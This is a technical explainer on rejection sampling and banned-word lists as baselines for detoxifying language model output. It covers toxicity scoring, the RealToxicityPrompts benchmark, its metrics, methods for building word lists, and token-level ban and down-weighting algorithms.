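# Rejection sampling and banned-word lists as baselines for reducing toxic language model output

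## What the two baselines are and how toxicity is scored

A language model trained on web text will sometimes produce insults, slurs or threats, occasionally even after an inoffensive prompt. Detoxification means making such output rarer, and much of it involves further training, either of the model or of an extra component that steers it. Two simpler approaches leave the model unchanged. The first, a banned-word list, forbids words and phrases typical of toxic text or makes them less likely during generation. The second, rejection sampling, checks the finished text with a toxicity classifier (a program trained to recognise abusive text) and generates a new text if the score is too high.

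Rejection sampling and banned-word lists are baselines, simple methods that researchers compare with a more elaborate one under the same conditions. The elaborate method has to beat them to justify its added complexity.

### How a language model generates text

Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common English word is usually one token, often including the space before it, while a rarer word may take two or three.

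At each step the network computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

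Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After the prompt "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Two settings reshape this distribution before the draw. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and that of "that" falls to 0.02, and at 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

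The other setting is the *p* of nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens that make little sense in a given context. Each has a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to make the text incoherent. To deal with this tail of the distribution, nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. With *p* = 0.9 in the example, "all", "the" and "your" add up to 0.92, so "that" drops out and the other three rise to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The size of the set varies from step to step, and it may hold a single token where one continuation is nearly certain.

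Temperature and *p* both affect which texts the model generates and how often, so two toxicity figures are comparable only if they were measured at the same temperature and *p*.

### Where each baseline acts

Suppose, for illustration, that "your" is on a list of toxic words. A word ban sets its logit to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its probability exactly zero and raises the probabilities of the other three words in the example to 0.52, 0.39 and 0.09. Down-weighting only lowers the logit. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "your" reduces its probability from 0.15 to about 0.02, and the model can still produce the word when the context strongly favors it. The program repeats either operation at every token.

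In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) handled listed words that span several tokens by blocking only the token that would complete the word, so the model could still use the earlier tokens in harmless words that begin the same way.

Rejection sampling acts only after these steps, when the text is complete. The model might write "So long and thanks for all the help with the garden", and the classifier then scores the whole text. If the limit is 0.1 and the score is 0.02, the program keeps the text. If the score is 0.6, the program discards all of it, including any harmless parts, and starts again from the prompt.

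Rejection sampling could take a very long time on a prompt where nearly every draw fails, so practical versions limit the number of draws. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, drew at most four texts per output. They stopped at the first one that scored below 0.01 on a toxicity classifier they had trained themselves, and if none did, they returned the lowest-scoring of the four. This is rejection sampling with a fallback to best-of-K, which draws K outputs and returns the one with the lowest toxicity score.

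A banned-word list matches only words, so an ordinary list would miss "Nobody would miss you if you left." Rejection sampling with a classifier that scores the whole sentence might flag it, and may allow a harmless use of a word that a list would block. However, rejection sampling takes more computation. With a cap of four samples, one output can require four full generations and four classifier runs, while a list adds almost no computation.

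### What a toxicity score means

Most of this research has scored toxicity with the Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The API also scores narrower attributes, such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack, but detoxification papers mostly report the general toxicity score.

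The labels behind the score are slightly broader than the published definition. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the people who labelled the training comments were told that either was enough. The classifier also receives only the text, with no information about who is speaking to whom, so a joke between friends gets the same score as the same words from a stranger.

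The toxicity score runs from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, describes it as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, and gives the example of "You are an idiot": a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. The score therefore doesn't measure severity. Welbl and colleagues likewise note that a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 indicates a more certain prediction, not a more severe text. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half its readers would miss.

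Gehman and colleagues thought the score could be read literally as a probability, because Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier with isotonic regression, which adjusts scores to match observed frequencies while preserving their order. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic, which no real body of text resembles.

In a collection where half the texts are toxic, a score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 2 texts in 100 are toxic, and the toxic and non-toxic ones otherwise look the same as before, the odds become 4 × 2/98, or a probability of about 0.08. The objection therefore seems right, and it rules out reading the share of texts above 0.5 as the true share of toxic texts. It matters less when two methods are compared by counting texts above the same cut-off, because the correction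 never reverses the order of two scores.

Human readers also disagree with high scores fairly often. Jigsaw retrained the classifier over the years without numbering the versions, so scores from different dates may not match. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

### How RealToxicityPrompts was built

Measuring how often a model produces toxic text requires prompts for it to continue. RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, became the usual source. They built it from the OpenWebText Corpus, about 8 million English documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The corpus is an open imitation of the training data for GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which they tested their detoxification methods.

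RealToxicityPrompts split its source documents into sentences, dropped any shorter than 64 or longer than 1,024 characters, and scored the rest with the Perspective API. It then sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range (such as 0 to 0.25), for a total of 100,000. It cut each sentence in half by word count, used the first half as the prompt and the second as the original human continuation, and scored each half separately. After filtering, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic, with a score of at least 0.5, and 77,272 as non-toxic. The average prompt is about 12 tokens long.

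The sentences were sampled so that half scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but only about 22% of the prompts do. The toxic part of a sentence is usually in one half of it, so many prompts are harmless beginnings of sentences that later became toxic. The sampling also makes the set far more toxic than ordinary text, since only about 2% of the documents in the source corpus scored 0.5 or more. RealToxicityPrompts is therefore a stress test, and results on it do not estimate how often users of a product would see toxic output.

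The standard procedure is to generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using temperature 1 and nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9, and to score every continuation. Papers generally report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. Many add an unprompted condition, in which the model is given only a start marker.

Welbl and colleagues note that a 20-token text can give too little context to judge its toxicity, and that cutting text off at a fixed length can leave a fragment of the last word that looks like a swearword. They also tested longer texts, trimmed to the last complete sentence, and their overall observations were similar.

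### The two toxicity metrics

Each prompt has 25 scores, and both of the usual metrics use only the highest. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of that highest score over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts whose highest score is at least 0.5, meaning that at least one continuation counts as toxic.

For example, a model might write four continuations for each of two prompts. The first prompt's continuations score 0.05, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.08, and the second's score 0.12, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.45. The maxima are 0.62 and 0.45, so expected maximum toxicity is 0.535 and toxicity probability is 0.5. Both are worst-case measures, so they can be high even when most of a model's output is not toxic. The average of all eight scores here is 0.22.

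They also depend heavily on the number of continuations per prompt. If each continuation is toxic with probability *q*, independently of the others, then at least one of *n* continuations is toxic with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For *q* = 0.02 and *n* = 25, that is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 0.40, so a model whose continuations are toxic 2% of the time would produce at least one toxic continuation for about 40% of prompts.

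| Chance that one continuation is toxic | At least one of 10 | At least one of 25 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

A fair comparison of two methods therefore needs the same number of continuations per prompt from each. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 per prompt for most methods but only 10 for PPLM, which steers the model with a trained classifier and took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. Drawing fewer continuations lowers the expected value of both metrics, regardless of the method. For rejection sampling, each of the 25 continuations must be a final output of the whole procedure. With a cap of four attempts per output, a single prompt can take up to 100 generations.

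The formula cannot convert a published toxicity probability back into a per-continuation rate, because prompts differ in how often they lead to toxic text. If half the prompts never led to toxic text and the other half did so with probability 0.04 per continuation, the average rate would still be 0.02, but toxicity probability would be about 0.32 instead of 0.40. To report how often a single output is toxic, a paper has to count toxic outputs directly.

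### Perplexity

A method can reach a perfect toxicity score by producing gibberish, or nothing at all, so papers report a measure of language quality alongside. The usual one is perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens, take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, average these logarithms, change the sign, and raise *e* to the result:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

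If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Papers sometimes report only the loss per token, which is the average log probability with its sign changed. Welbl and colleagues report a loss of 2.40 for their model, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 11. Gehman and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 18 for GPT-2, but the difference means little because the models split text into different tokens and were tested on different texts.

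Papers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some measure how well the detoxified model predicts human-written text it was not trained on. Others measure how well a language model predicts the text that the detoxified model generated. Lower perplexity is usually better in both cases, but in the second only up to a point. Holtzman and colleagues argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, because text with a much lower perplexity tends to be repetitive.

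Perplexity on human text is a poor measure of both baselines. A strict word ban gives probability zero to any sentence that contains a listed word, so one such sentence in the test set makes the perplexity infinite. Rejection sampling doesn't change the next-token probabilities, so the model's perplexity on human text stays the same however many outputs the classifier rejects. For both baselines, the perplexity of the text they output is the useful measure.

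## Choosing the words and phrases to suppress

A word ban needs a list of words, and down-weighting needs either a list or a weight for every token. Someone running these baselines can download an existing list, extract one from text labelled as toxic or non-toxic, or train weights on such text. The choice matters a great deal because the method has no other information about what is toxic.

### Ready-made lists

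Gehman and colleagues took their banned words from a public list, Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). Shutterstock, a stock photograph company, made the list to keep unwelcome words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. It chose entries by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and admits that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures. It publishes 28 lists, in languages including Arabic and Klingon, under a licence that allows free reuse with credit.

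Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, counted 403 words in Shutterstock's English list. They compared it with a 958-word list that has more variants of each word. Together the two lists hold 965 different words, so the longer one contains all but 7 of Shutterstock's.

The English entries include swearwords and slurs, but also plain sexual vocabulary such as "sex" and "porn". An autocomplete tool that never suggests "sex" barely inconveniences its users, who can type the word themselves, but a language model under the same ban can't write "sex education" or "sex discrimination". Someone listing words unfit for search suggestions also has no particular reason to include everyday insults such as "loser", which are common in toxic comments.

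The best evidence on innocent uses of banned words comes from C4, a large web corpus for training language models, whose makers discarded every page that contained a listed word. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics, and the list disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups.

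The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21%. Discarded pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens and surviving ones about 430. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, and a single match removed the whole page. A word ban is milder because it blocks the word and lets the text continue, so the C4 figures overstate the effect the same list would have during generation. They do show how often the listed words appear in ordinary writing.

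The same word can appear in harmless and abusive sentences. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects news-corpus sentences that contain commonly blocked words. One is a question about whether gays and lesbians lack political power. Another is a suggestion that people awaiting trial should be raped. Banning "raped" would block that sentence, but it would also block an accurate court report that uses the word.

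Other ready-made lists have similar problems. *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor to the Shutterstock list, describes the original as no longer maintained. It merges many lists from the web into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, which native speakers are still being asked to review. NYU's *Banned* discusses the 1,170 words that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot blocked. Dolan-Gavitt, the researcher quoted there, thought some words were blocked more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, keeps a directory of further lists. The directory includes a guide from the British regulator Ofcom to public attitudes towards offensive language on television and radio.

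A ready-made list is free, needs no labelled text and lets researchers test the same words in different papers, if each paper states which version it used. Newer methods still start from one. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) changes how the program enforces a ban, but the input is still a list of forbidden expressions.

### Extracting salient n-grams from labelled text

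An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and a salient toxic n-gram is one that is much more frequent in toxic text than in non-toxic text. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, used a simple score to find such phrases for a different purpose. They wanted to turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa, and began by deleting the words that carried the sentiment. Applied to toxicity, their score for an n-gram *u* is:

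salience(*u*) = (count of *u* in toxic text + λ) / (count of *u* in non-toxic text + λ)

The smoothing constant λ, which Li and colleagues set to 1, prevents division by zero when an n-gram never occurs in the non-toxic text. Every n-gram that scores above a chosen cut-off goes on the list.

Suppose the toxic and non-toxic collections are the same size, and an insult occurs 90 times in the toxic one and 4 times in the other. Its salience is 91/5 = 18.2. A word for a minority group that occurs 60 and 20 times has a salience of 61/21 = 2.9. A cut-off of 5 puts only the insult on the list. Lowering it to 2.5 adds the identity word, so the model can no longer name the group.

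There is no general rule for choosing the cut-off. Li and colleagues used 15 for Yelp reviews, 5.5 for Amazon reviews and 5 for image captions. They chose these values by reading the resulting phrases and adjusting slightly on development data. The identity word in the example would fall below all three cut-offs, but a real identity word could score higher.

Words for minority groups correlate with toxicity scores partly because people insult groups by name. Toxicity classifiers can strengthen the correlation, because they tend to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention a minority. In RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues found that a prompt's toxicity score had a correlation of 0.10 with the words "woman", "gay" and "black", compared with 0.04 for "man", "straight" and "white". Swearwords had a much higher correlation of 0.43, so a fairly high cut-off should separate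 most swearwords from most identity words. A person still needs to review the entries near the cut-off.

Li and colleagues also compared their marked words with human judgement by paying people to rewrite review sentences with the opposite sentiment. On average, these writers changed 72% of the marked words in Yelp reviews and 54% in Amazon reviews. In a sample of the Yelp cases, 84% of the marked words that writers had kept expressed sentiment, but the writers had changed the context instead, for example by turning "don't like" into "like". The method found mostly relevant words, but a word's effect depended on its neighbours, as the effect of "idiot" does in "nobody called you an idiot".

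The count ratio uses raw counts, so it depends on the relative size of the two collections. If the toxic collection in the example were a tenth as large, the insult would occur about 9 times and score only 10/5 = 2. Sampling equal amounts of text from each collection avoids this problem.

The ratio also gives rare words inflated scores. A user name that appears 5 times in one hostile thread and nowhere else scores 6/1 = 6, twice as much as the identity word. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, had the same problem when they looked for words that distinguish Republican from Democratic senators in speeches about abortion. The odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times higher for Republicans, which makes sense, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times higher.

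Their remedy was to take account of how uncertain each estimate is. Write *y* for the count of a word in toxic text (T) or non-toxic text (N), and *n* for the total number of words in that text. The Dirichlet prior is a set of imaginary counts, α for the word in question and α₀ for all words together, which the formula adds to the real ones. The log-odds ratio is then:

δ = log[ (*y*_T + α) / (*n*_T + α₀ − *y*_T − α) ] − log[ (*y*_N + α) / (*n*_N + α₀ − *y*_N − α) ]

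The variance of δ is approximately 1/(*y*_T + α) + 1/(*y*_N + α), and dividing δ by the square root of this variance gives a *z*-score. Monroe and colleagues illustrate selection with the usual cut-off of 1.96.

When the two collections are equally large and the word makes up a tiny part of each, the denominators inside the logarithms almost cancel, so with α = 1, δ is approximately the natural logarithm of the count ratio. For the insult, that is log 18.2 = 2.90. The variance is 1/91 + 1/5 = 0.21, its square root is 0.46, and *z* is 6.3.

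| Invented example | Toxic count | Non-toxic count | Count ratio | *z*-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 90 | 4 | 18.2 | 6.3 |
| Identity word | 60 | 20 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| User name | 5 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

Filtering by *z*-score removes the user name, though the variance formula is only rough for counts this small. However, the identity word now passes easily. A high *z*-score means that a difference between the collections is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a poor measure of how large the difference is. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, the identity word's *z*-score would rise to about 13, while its count ratio would stay near 3.

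It therefore makes sense to require both a *z*-score above 1.96 and a count ratio above, say, 5. In the example, only the insult meets both conditions. Some entries will still get through by chance. If 10,000 words had no real connection with toxicity, about 250 would have a *z*-score above 1.96 on the toxic side.

Monroe and colleagues also recommend an informative prior, in which α is larger for words that are common in general text. This prior pulls the estimate for a common word towards no difference unless the evidence is strong. If the prior added 40 imaginary uses of the identity word to each collection, the counts would become 100 and 60, and *z* would fall from 4.2 to 3.1.

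Extracting words from labelled text suits a specific model or domain better than using a ready-made list, and it can find insults that the author of a general list never thought of. However, it needs a lot of labelled text, and the quality of the resulting list depends on the quality of the labels.

### Learning a weight for every token

VOCAB-SHIFT, which Gehman and colleagues tested on GPT-2, learns numbers for every token in the vocabulary and adds them to the logits during generation, so it needs neither a list nor a cut-off. Because it requires training, it is on the border between a simple baseline and a learned method, but once trained it works as a fixed form of down-weighting.

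For training data, Gehman and colleagues scored the documents of the OpenWebText Corpus for toxicity and took the most toxic 2% and the least toxic 2%, about 150,000 documents each. The average score was 0.59 in the toxic group and 0.02 in the other. None of these documents had supplied prompts for RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers trained on a sample with equal numbers from both groups.

The trainable part is a table with one row per token and two columns, one for toxic text and one for non-toxic text. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the table holds about 100,000 numbers, compared with 124 million in the model, which stays frozen. Each training document has the label (1, 0) or (0, 1), and multiplying the table by the label selects one column. GPT-2 computes its usual logits at every position in the document, and the program adds the selected column to all of them. The program then adjusts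 that column to make the actual next tokens more probable, the same objective as in ordinary language model training. The learning rate was 0.001, twenty times the rate Gehman and colleagues used to retrain the whole model.

Under this objective, training adjusts each token's weight until the number of times the adjusted model predicts the token, summed over all positions, equals the number of times it occurs. Suppose that plain GPT-2 would predict an insult 500 times in the non-toxic documents, but it occurs only 50 times. Its weight in the non-toxic column would then settle near log(50/500) = −2.3, which makes the insult about ten times less likely. During generation, Gehman and colleagues selected the non-toxic column and multiplied it by 3, which would make the insult about a thousand times less likely.

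These weights therefore correct GPT-2's predictions, while the count ratio compares two collections of text. If GPT-2 already predicts fairly accurately from the context how rare an insult will be in a polite document, the insult's weight stays close to zero, however offensive the word. As a result, the method may do little against some of the words that a list would ban.

The weights can also reflect differences other than toxicity. The most and least toxic web documents probably differ in subject as well as tone, so the non-toxic column may favour words from the subjects that polite documents tend to cover. Sorting the tokens by weight and reading both ends of the ranking is an easy way to check.

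### Phrases, inflections, respellings and other languages

A list of single words misses insults made of harmless words, such as "waste of space". Li and colleagues considered phrases of up to four words. Longer phrases match fewer harmless sentences, but they are rarer, so their counts are less reliable. Phrases are most useful for identity words, because a practitioner can ban an abusive phrase that names a group without banning the group's name.

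An exact-match list needs a separate entry for each inflected form. Matching any text that contains a listed word avoids this but also catches harmless words. The standard example is the English town name "Scunthorpe". Regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, are more precise. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses 16 of them for profanity. The pattern `\bcrap(py|s)?\b` matches "crap", "crappy" and "craps" but not "scrap", because `\b` marks the edge of a word. A plus sign allows the preceding letter to repeat, so `\bwtf+\b` also matches "wtffff".

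Such patterns work well on finished text, but a word ban usually needs every form written out, because each spelling corresponds to its own sequence of tokens. If the list also has to cover lower case, an initial capital and all capitals, each with and without a preceding space, the 403 English words would become 2,418 strings. Respellings such as "id!ot" are too numerous to list, and banning the standard spelling makes every alternative more likely, so it helps to check the model's output for respellings after applying the ban.

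Translation is a poor way to build a list for another language. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) started with 50 English entries and looked up related terms in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. Some results were nonsense, such as the Italian "pezzo di coda", a literal translation of the slang phrase "piece of tail". Native speakers then removed entries that weren't clearly profane, which left 19 in German and between 42 and 48 each in French, Italian and Spanish.

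Ambiguous words pose the same problem in every language. The Dutch word list in *Fietje* (2024), a paper on a Dutch language model, includes "zak", which means "bag" but can also be an insult. The list's makers accepted this because they were filtering training documents and could do without some good ones. In a word ban, the same entry would stop the model from using "zak" even to mean "bag".

### Auditing a list against harmless text

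The audit of banned web addresses in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) is a good model for auditing a banned-word list. The initial list, originally meant for universities, had about 4.6 million addresses and matched 6 million of 832 million web pages, or 0.73%. A single address accounted for up to 79,000 matches. The researchers inspected by hand every address with more than 4,000 matches and removed the harmless ones, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. They removed fewer than 100 addresses, which had caused a large part of the filtering.

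To find entries that would suppress harmless uses, developers can run the banned-word list on harmless text, count the matches for each entry, and read example sentences for the entries that match most often. Fifty random sentences are enough to estimate the share of harmless uses to within about 14 percentage points. Counting matches in toxic text generated by the model also helps, since an entry that matches many harmless sentences and almost no toxic ones brings little benefit.

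Some of the harmless text used to audit a banned-word list should come from sources known to be legitimate, such as health advice, court reporting and community newspapers, and not only from sentences with low toxicity scores. If the classifier overrates the toxicity of sentences about gay people, many of them will be left out of the sample, and the audit will miss the damage the list does to such sentences. None of the text should have been used to build the list.

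If a word on the list fails the audit, a phrase can sometimes replace it, or the program can down-weight the word instead of banning it. The audit should keep separate counts for each kind of source, because a word that is rare in general text can be essential to one subject, as "sex" is to health advice.

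## Suppressing listed words while the model writes

Most of the ways a word ban goes wrong come from the mismatch between the words on the list and the tokens a language model produces.

### The word-ban algorithm

Before generation starts, the program runs every listed word through the model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and stores the result as a sequence of token numbers. It does this once with a leading space and once without, because the two forms normally have different numbers. At each step of generation, it then does the following:

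1. The model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. For each stored sequence, the program checks whether the text so far ends with all of the sequence's tokens except the last.
3. If it does, the program sets the logit of the last token to minus infinity.
4. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws a token and adds it to the text.

Suppose a tokenizer splits " nitwit" into " nit" and "wit". When the text ends in " nit", the program blocks "wit". Both tokens remain available at every other step, so the model can still write "nitrogen" or "half-wit". A word that is a single token has no earlier tokens to match, so the program blocks it at every step.

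Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation of a widely used library for running language models, shows the effect of leaving out a word's leading space. A small model continues the prompt "The full name of Donald is Donald" with "John Trump Sr." Penalising "Trump" without the space changes nothing, because the model was about to produce the token that includes the space. Penalising " Trump" changes the continuation to "John Harper".

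OpenAI's instructions for developers include a similar example, in which banning "time" takes two token numbers, 2435 for the bare word and 640 for the word after a space. With both banned, the model continues "Once upon a" with "midnight dreary". OpenAI then bans "pot" with only one number, which leaves one of its two forms available.

The comparison in step 2 should include the end of the prompt. If a list contains the phrase "waste of space" and the prompt ends with "waste of", a program that checks only newly generated tokens will let the model complete the phrase.

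The ban also has to come before nucleus sampling. If a listed word has a probability of 0.95 and *p* is 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps only that word, and banning it then would leave no words to sample.

### Innocent words and unusual tokenisations

A cruder ban forbids the first token of each listed word at every step. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

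Blocking only the token that completes a listed word avoids most of this damage. It still blocks some harmless words, because the program must act before it has seen whether the word continues. If "cat" itself were on the list, the ban would stop the model from writing "cat" and so rule out "catatonic" too.

The completing-token ban can also leave the model in the middle of a word. If the text ends in " nit" and "wit" is banned, the model has to finish the word some other way, and may produce a different word or a non-word. Hugging Face suggests either using beam search, which develops several continuations in parallel and can drop one that reaches a dead end, or penalising the word's earlier tokens as well. Beam search is of little use for the standard toxicity test, which draws continuations at random, and penalising earlier tokens brings back the problem with "cat".

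The token counts that papers report can overstate how much a method bans. Ahmed and colleagues started from a downloaded list of bad words, added a copy of each word with a leading space, and tokenised everything. This gave 871 different tokens, which they describe as only possibly bad, since some are bad only next to certain others. Their rule forbids any text that contains the full token sequence of a listed word, starting at any position. The rule has to track the 871 tokens, but it treats all other tokens alike, so they merged the rest of the vocabulary into a single "good" token. Banning all 871 outright would block many harmless words.

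A listed word can also get through if the model spells it with different tokens. A tokenizer splits " nitwit" in one standard way, but the model chooses tokens one at a time and could produce " nit", "w" and "it". A reader would see the same word, but the token numbers wouldn't match the stored sequence.

Such spellings are usually very unlikely, but a ban makes them more likely. Suppose that after " nit" the model gives "wit" a probability of 0.95 and "w" a probability of 0.01. Blocking "wit" leaves 0.05 for everything else, so the probability of "w" rises to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

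Comparing text instead of token numbers solves this. Before each draw, the program can add each candidate token to the text so far and block the token if the result ends in a listed word. To save time, it can check only the candidates that have a realistic chance of being drawn. Ahmed and colleagues instead check the finished text. Their program converts the tokens back into a string, tokenises the string in the standard way, and rejects it if a listed token sequence appears.

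Neither check detects a banned word when its spelling changes. Paech and colleagues cite a 2023 study of machine translation by Jon and colleagues, in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings or closely related word forms.

### Down-weighting

Down-weighting subtracts a penalty λ from the logit of a listed token *v*. Its new probability is:

*p*′(*v*) ∝ *p*(*v*) × *e*^(−λ)

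The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Unlisted tokens keep their old values, and the program then rescales all the values so that they add up to 1. If a listed token has a probability of 0.2 and λ is 3, its value falls to 0.2 × 0.0498 = 0.00996. The unlisted tokens still add up to 0.8, so the listed token's new probability is 0.00996/0.80996, or about 0.012.

The effect depends on how strongly the context favours the word:

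| Original probability | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.00007 | below 0.00001 |
| 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.004 |

A penalty of 3 nearly eliminates a word that was one option among many, but barely affects one that the context makes almost certain. That exception is useful for "sex" before "education", but less useful when the word completes an insult the model has already begun.

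For the same reason, a penalty on the completing token suppresses words that span several tokens less. Suppose that " nit" has a probability of 0.2 and "wit" then has a probability of 0.95, so " nitwit" has a probability of 0.19. A penalty of 3 on "wit" lowers the probability of the word to about 0.10. If " nitwit" were a single token with a probability of 0.19, the same penalty would lower it to about 0.01. Words that span several tokens therefore need a larger penalty. Hugging Face's tool for down-weighting, the sequence-bias processor, applies the penalty only to the completing token, so a single λ for the whole list will suppress short, common words much more than rare ones.

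Choosing λ takes trial and error. In a recipe example, OpenAI added a number to the logit of "microwave" to make the word appear more often. Adding 1 often had no visible effect and adding 10 produced the word too often, so OpenAI settled on 5. Penalties can be tuned the same way, by measuring toxicity and fluency at each setting.

VOCAB-SHIFT, the method of Gehman and colleagues that learns a weight for every token, adds those weights to the logits at each step:

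new logits = logits + β*W**t*

*W* is the learned table, *t* is the label that selects its non-toxic column, and β is the strength, here 3. A token with weight *w* in that column gets a new probability proportional to *p* × *e*^(3*w*). This is equivalent to down-weighting with a separate λ of −3*w* for each token. Relative to a token with a weight of 0, a weight of −0.5 divides a token's probability by about 4.5, and a weight of +0.5 multiplies it by about 4.5.

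The paper's main text includes the label *t* in the formula, but the appendix leaves it out and describes β as a scaling term. The two versions agree only if the β in the appendix already contains the label.

VOCAB-SHIFT uses the same weights at every step, so it doesn't need to track the preceding tokens. As a result, it can't distinguish the " nit" of "nitwit" from the " nit" of "nitrogen".

### Waiting for the whole phrase

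Word bans and down-weighting both act before the listed word is complete, whereas the Antislop sampler lets the model finish the word or phrase and then goes back. Paech and colleagues designed it to remove clichés of AI-written fiction, such as "voice barely above a whisper", but the mechanism works with any list.

The program stores the probabilities from every step. After each new token, it searches the text for listed words, phrases and regular expressions. When it finds one, it returns to the first token of the match and lowers that token's probability:

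*p*_new = *p*_old × 10^(−10*s*)

It then draws a new token from the adjusted distribution and continues generating. The strength *s* runs from 0 to 1. At *s* = 0.2 the penalized token becomes 100 times less likely, equivalent to a λ of about 4.6. At *s* = 1 it becomes ten billion times less likely.

The new draw uses min-p sampling, which discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Paech and colleagues give the example of a request for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list, with the cut-off set at 10%. After "The art of", "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", has 0.0005. With *s* = 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" drops to 0.0099. "Mural" is about 5% as likely as that, which is below the cut-off, so the program draws "Tapestry" again. It then allows the word at that position, because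 otherwise it would go back forever.

Backtracking's advantage over a word ban is clearest for phrases. If "waste of space" is on the list, a word ban lets the model write "You are a waste of" and only then blocks "space". The model may well choose "time", which is still an insult. Backtracking returns to the position of "waste", where the model can choose a different word. The backtracking sampler can also detect where a word ends, so an entry for "cat" doesn't affect "cation".

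To compare methods, Paech and colleagues generated 1,000 stories per condition with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, using lists of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. GPT-5 graded the writing from 0 to 100. The unmodified model scored 67.8. Token banning, which lowered the logits of banned tokens by 100, cut the score to 28 with the longest list, and the stories became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent. The Antislop sampler removed every listed pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher than the unmodified model's.

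These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of backtracking over a well-built word ban. The token ban in the comparison blocks the first token of each pattern, so it also blocks unlisted words that begin with that token. Paech and colleagues didn't compare the sampler with a ban on the token that completes a listed word. Their lists were also 5 to 20 times as long as Shutterstock's English list. The experiment is good evidence against banning the first token of every pattern on a long list, but it doesn't show how much backtracking would improve on the algorithm that Gehman and colleagues used.

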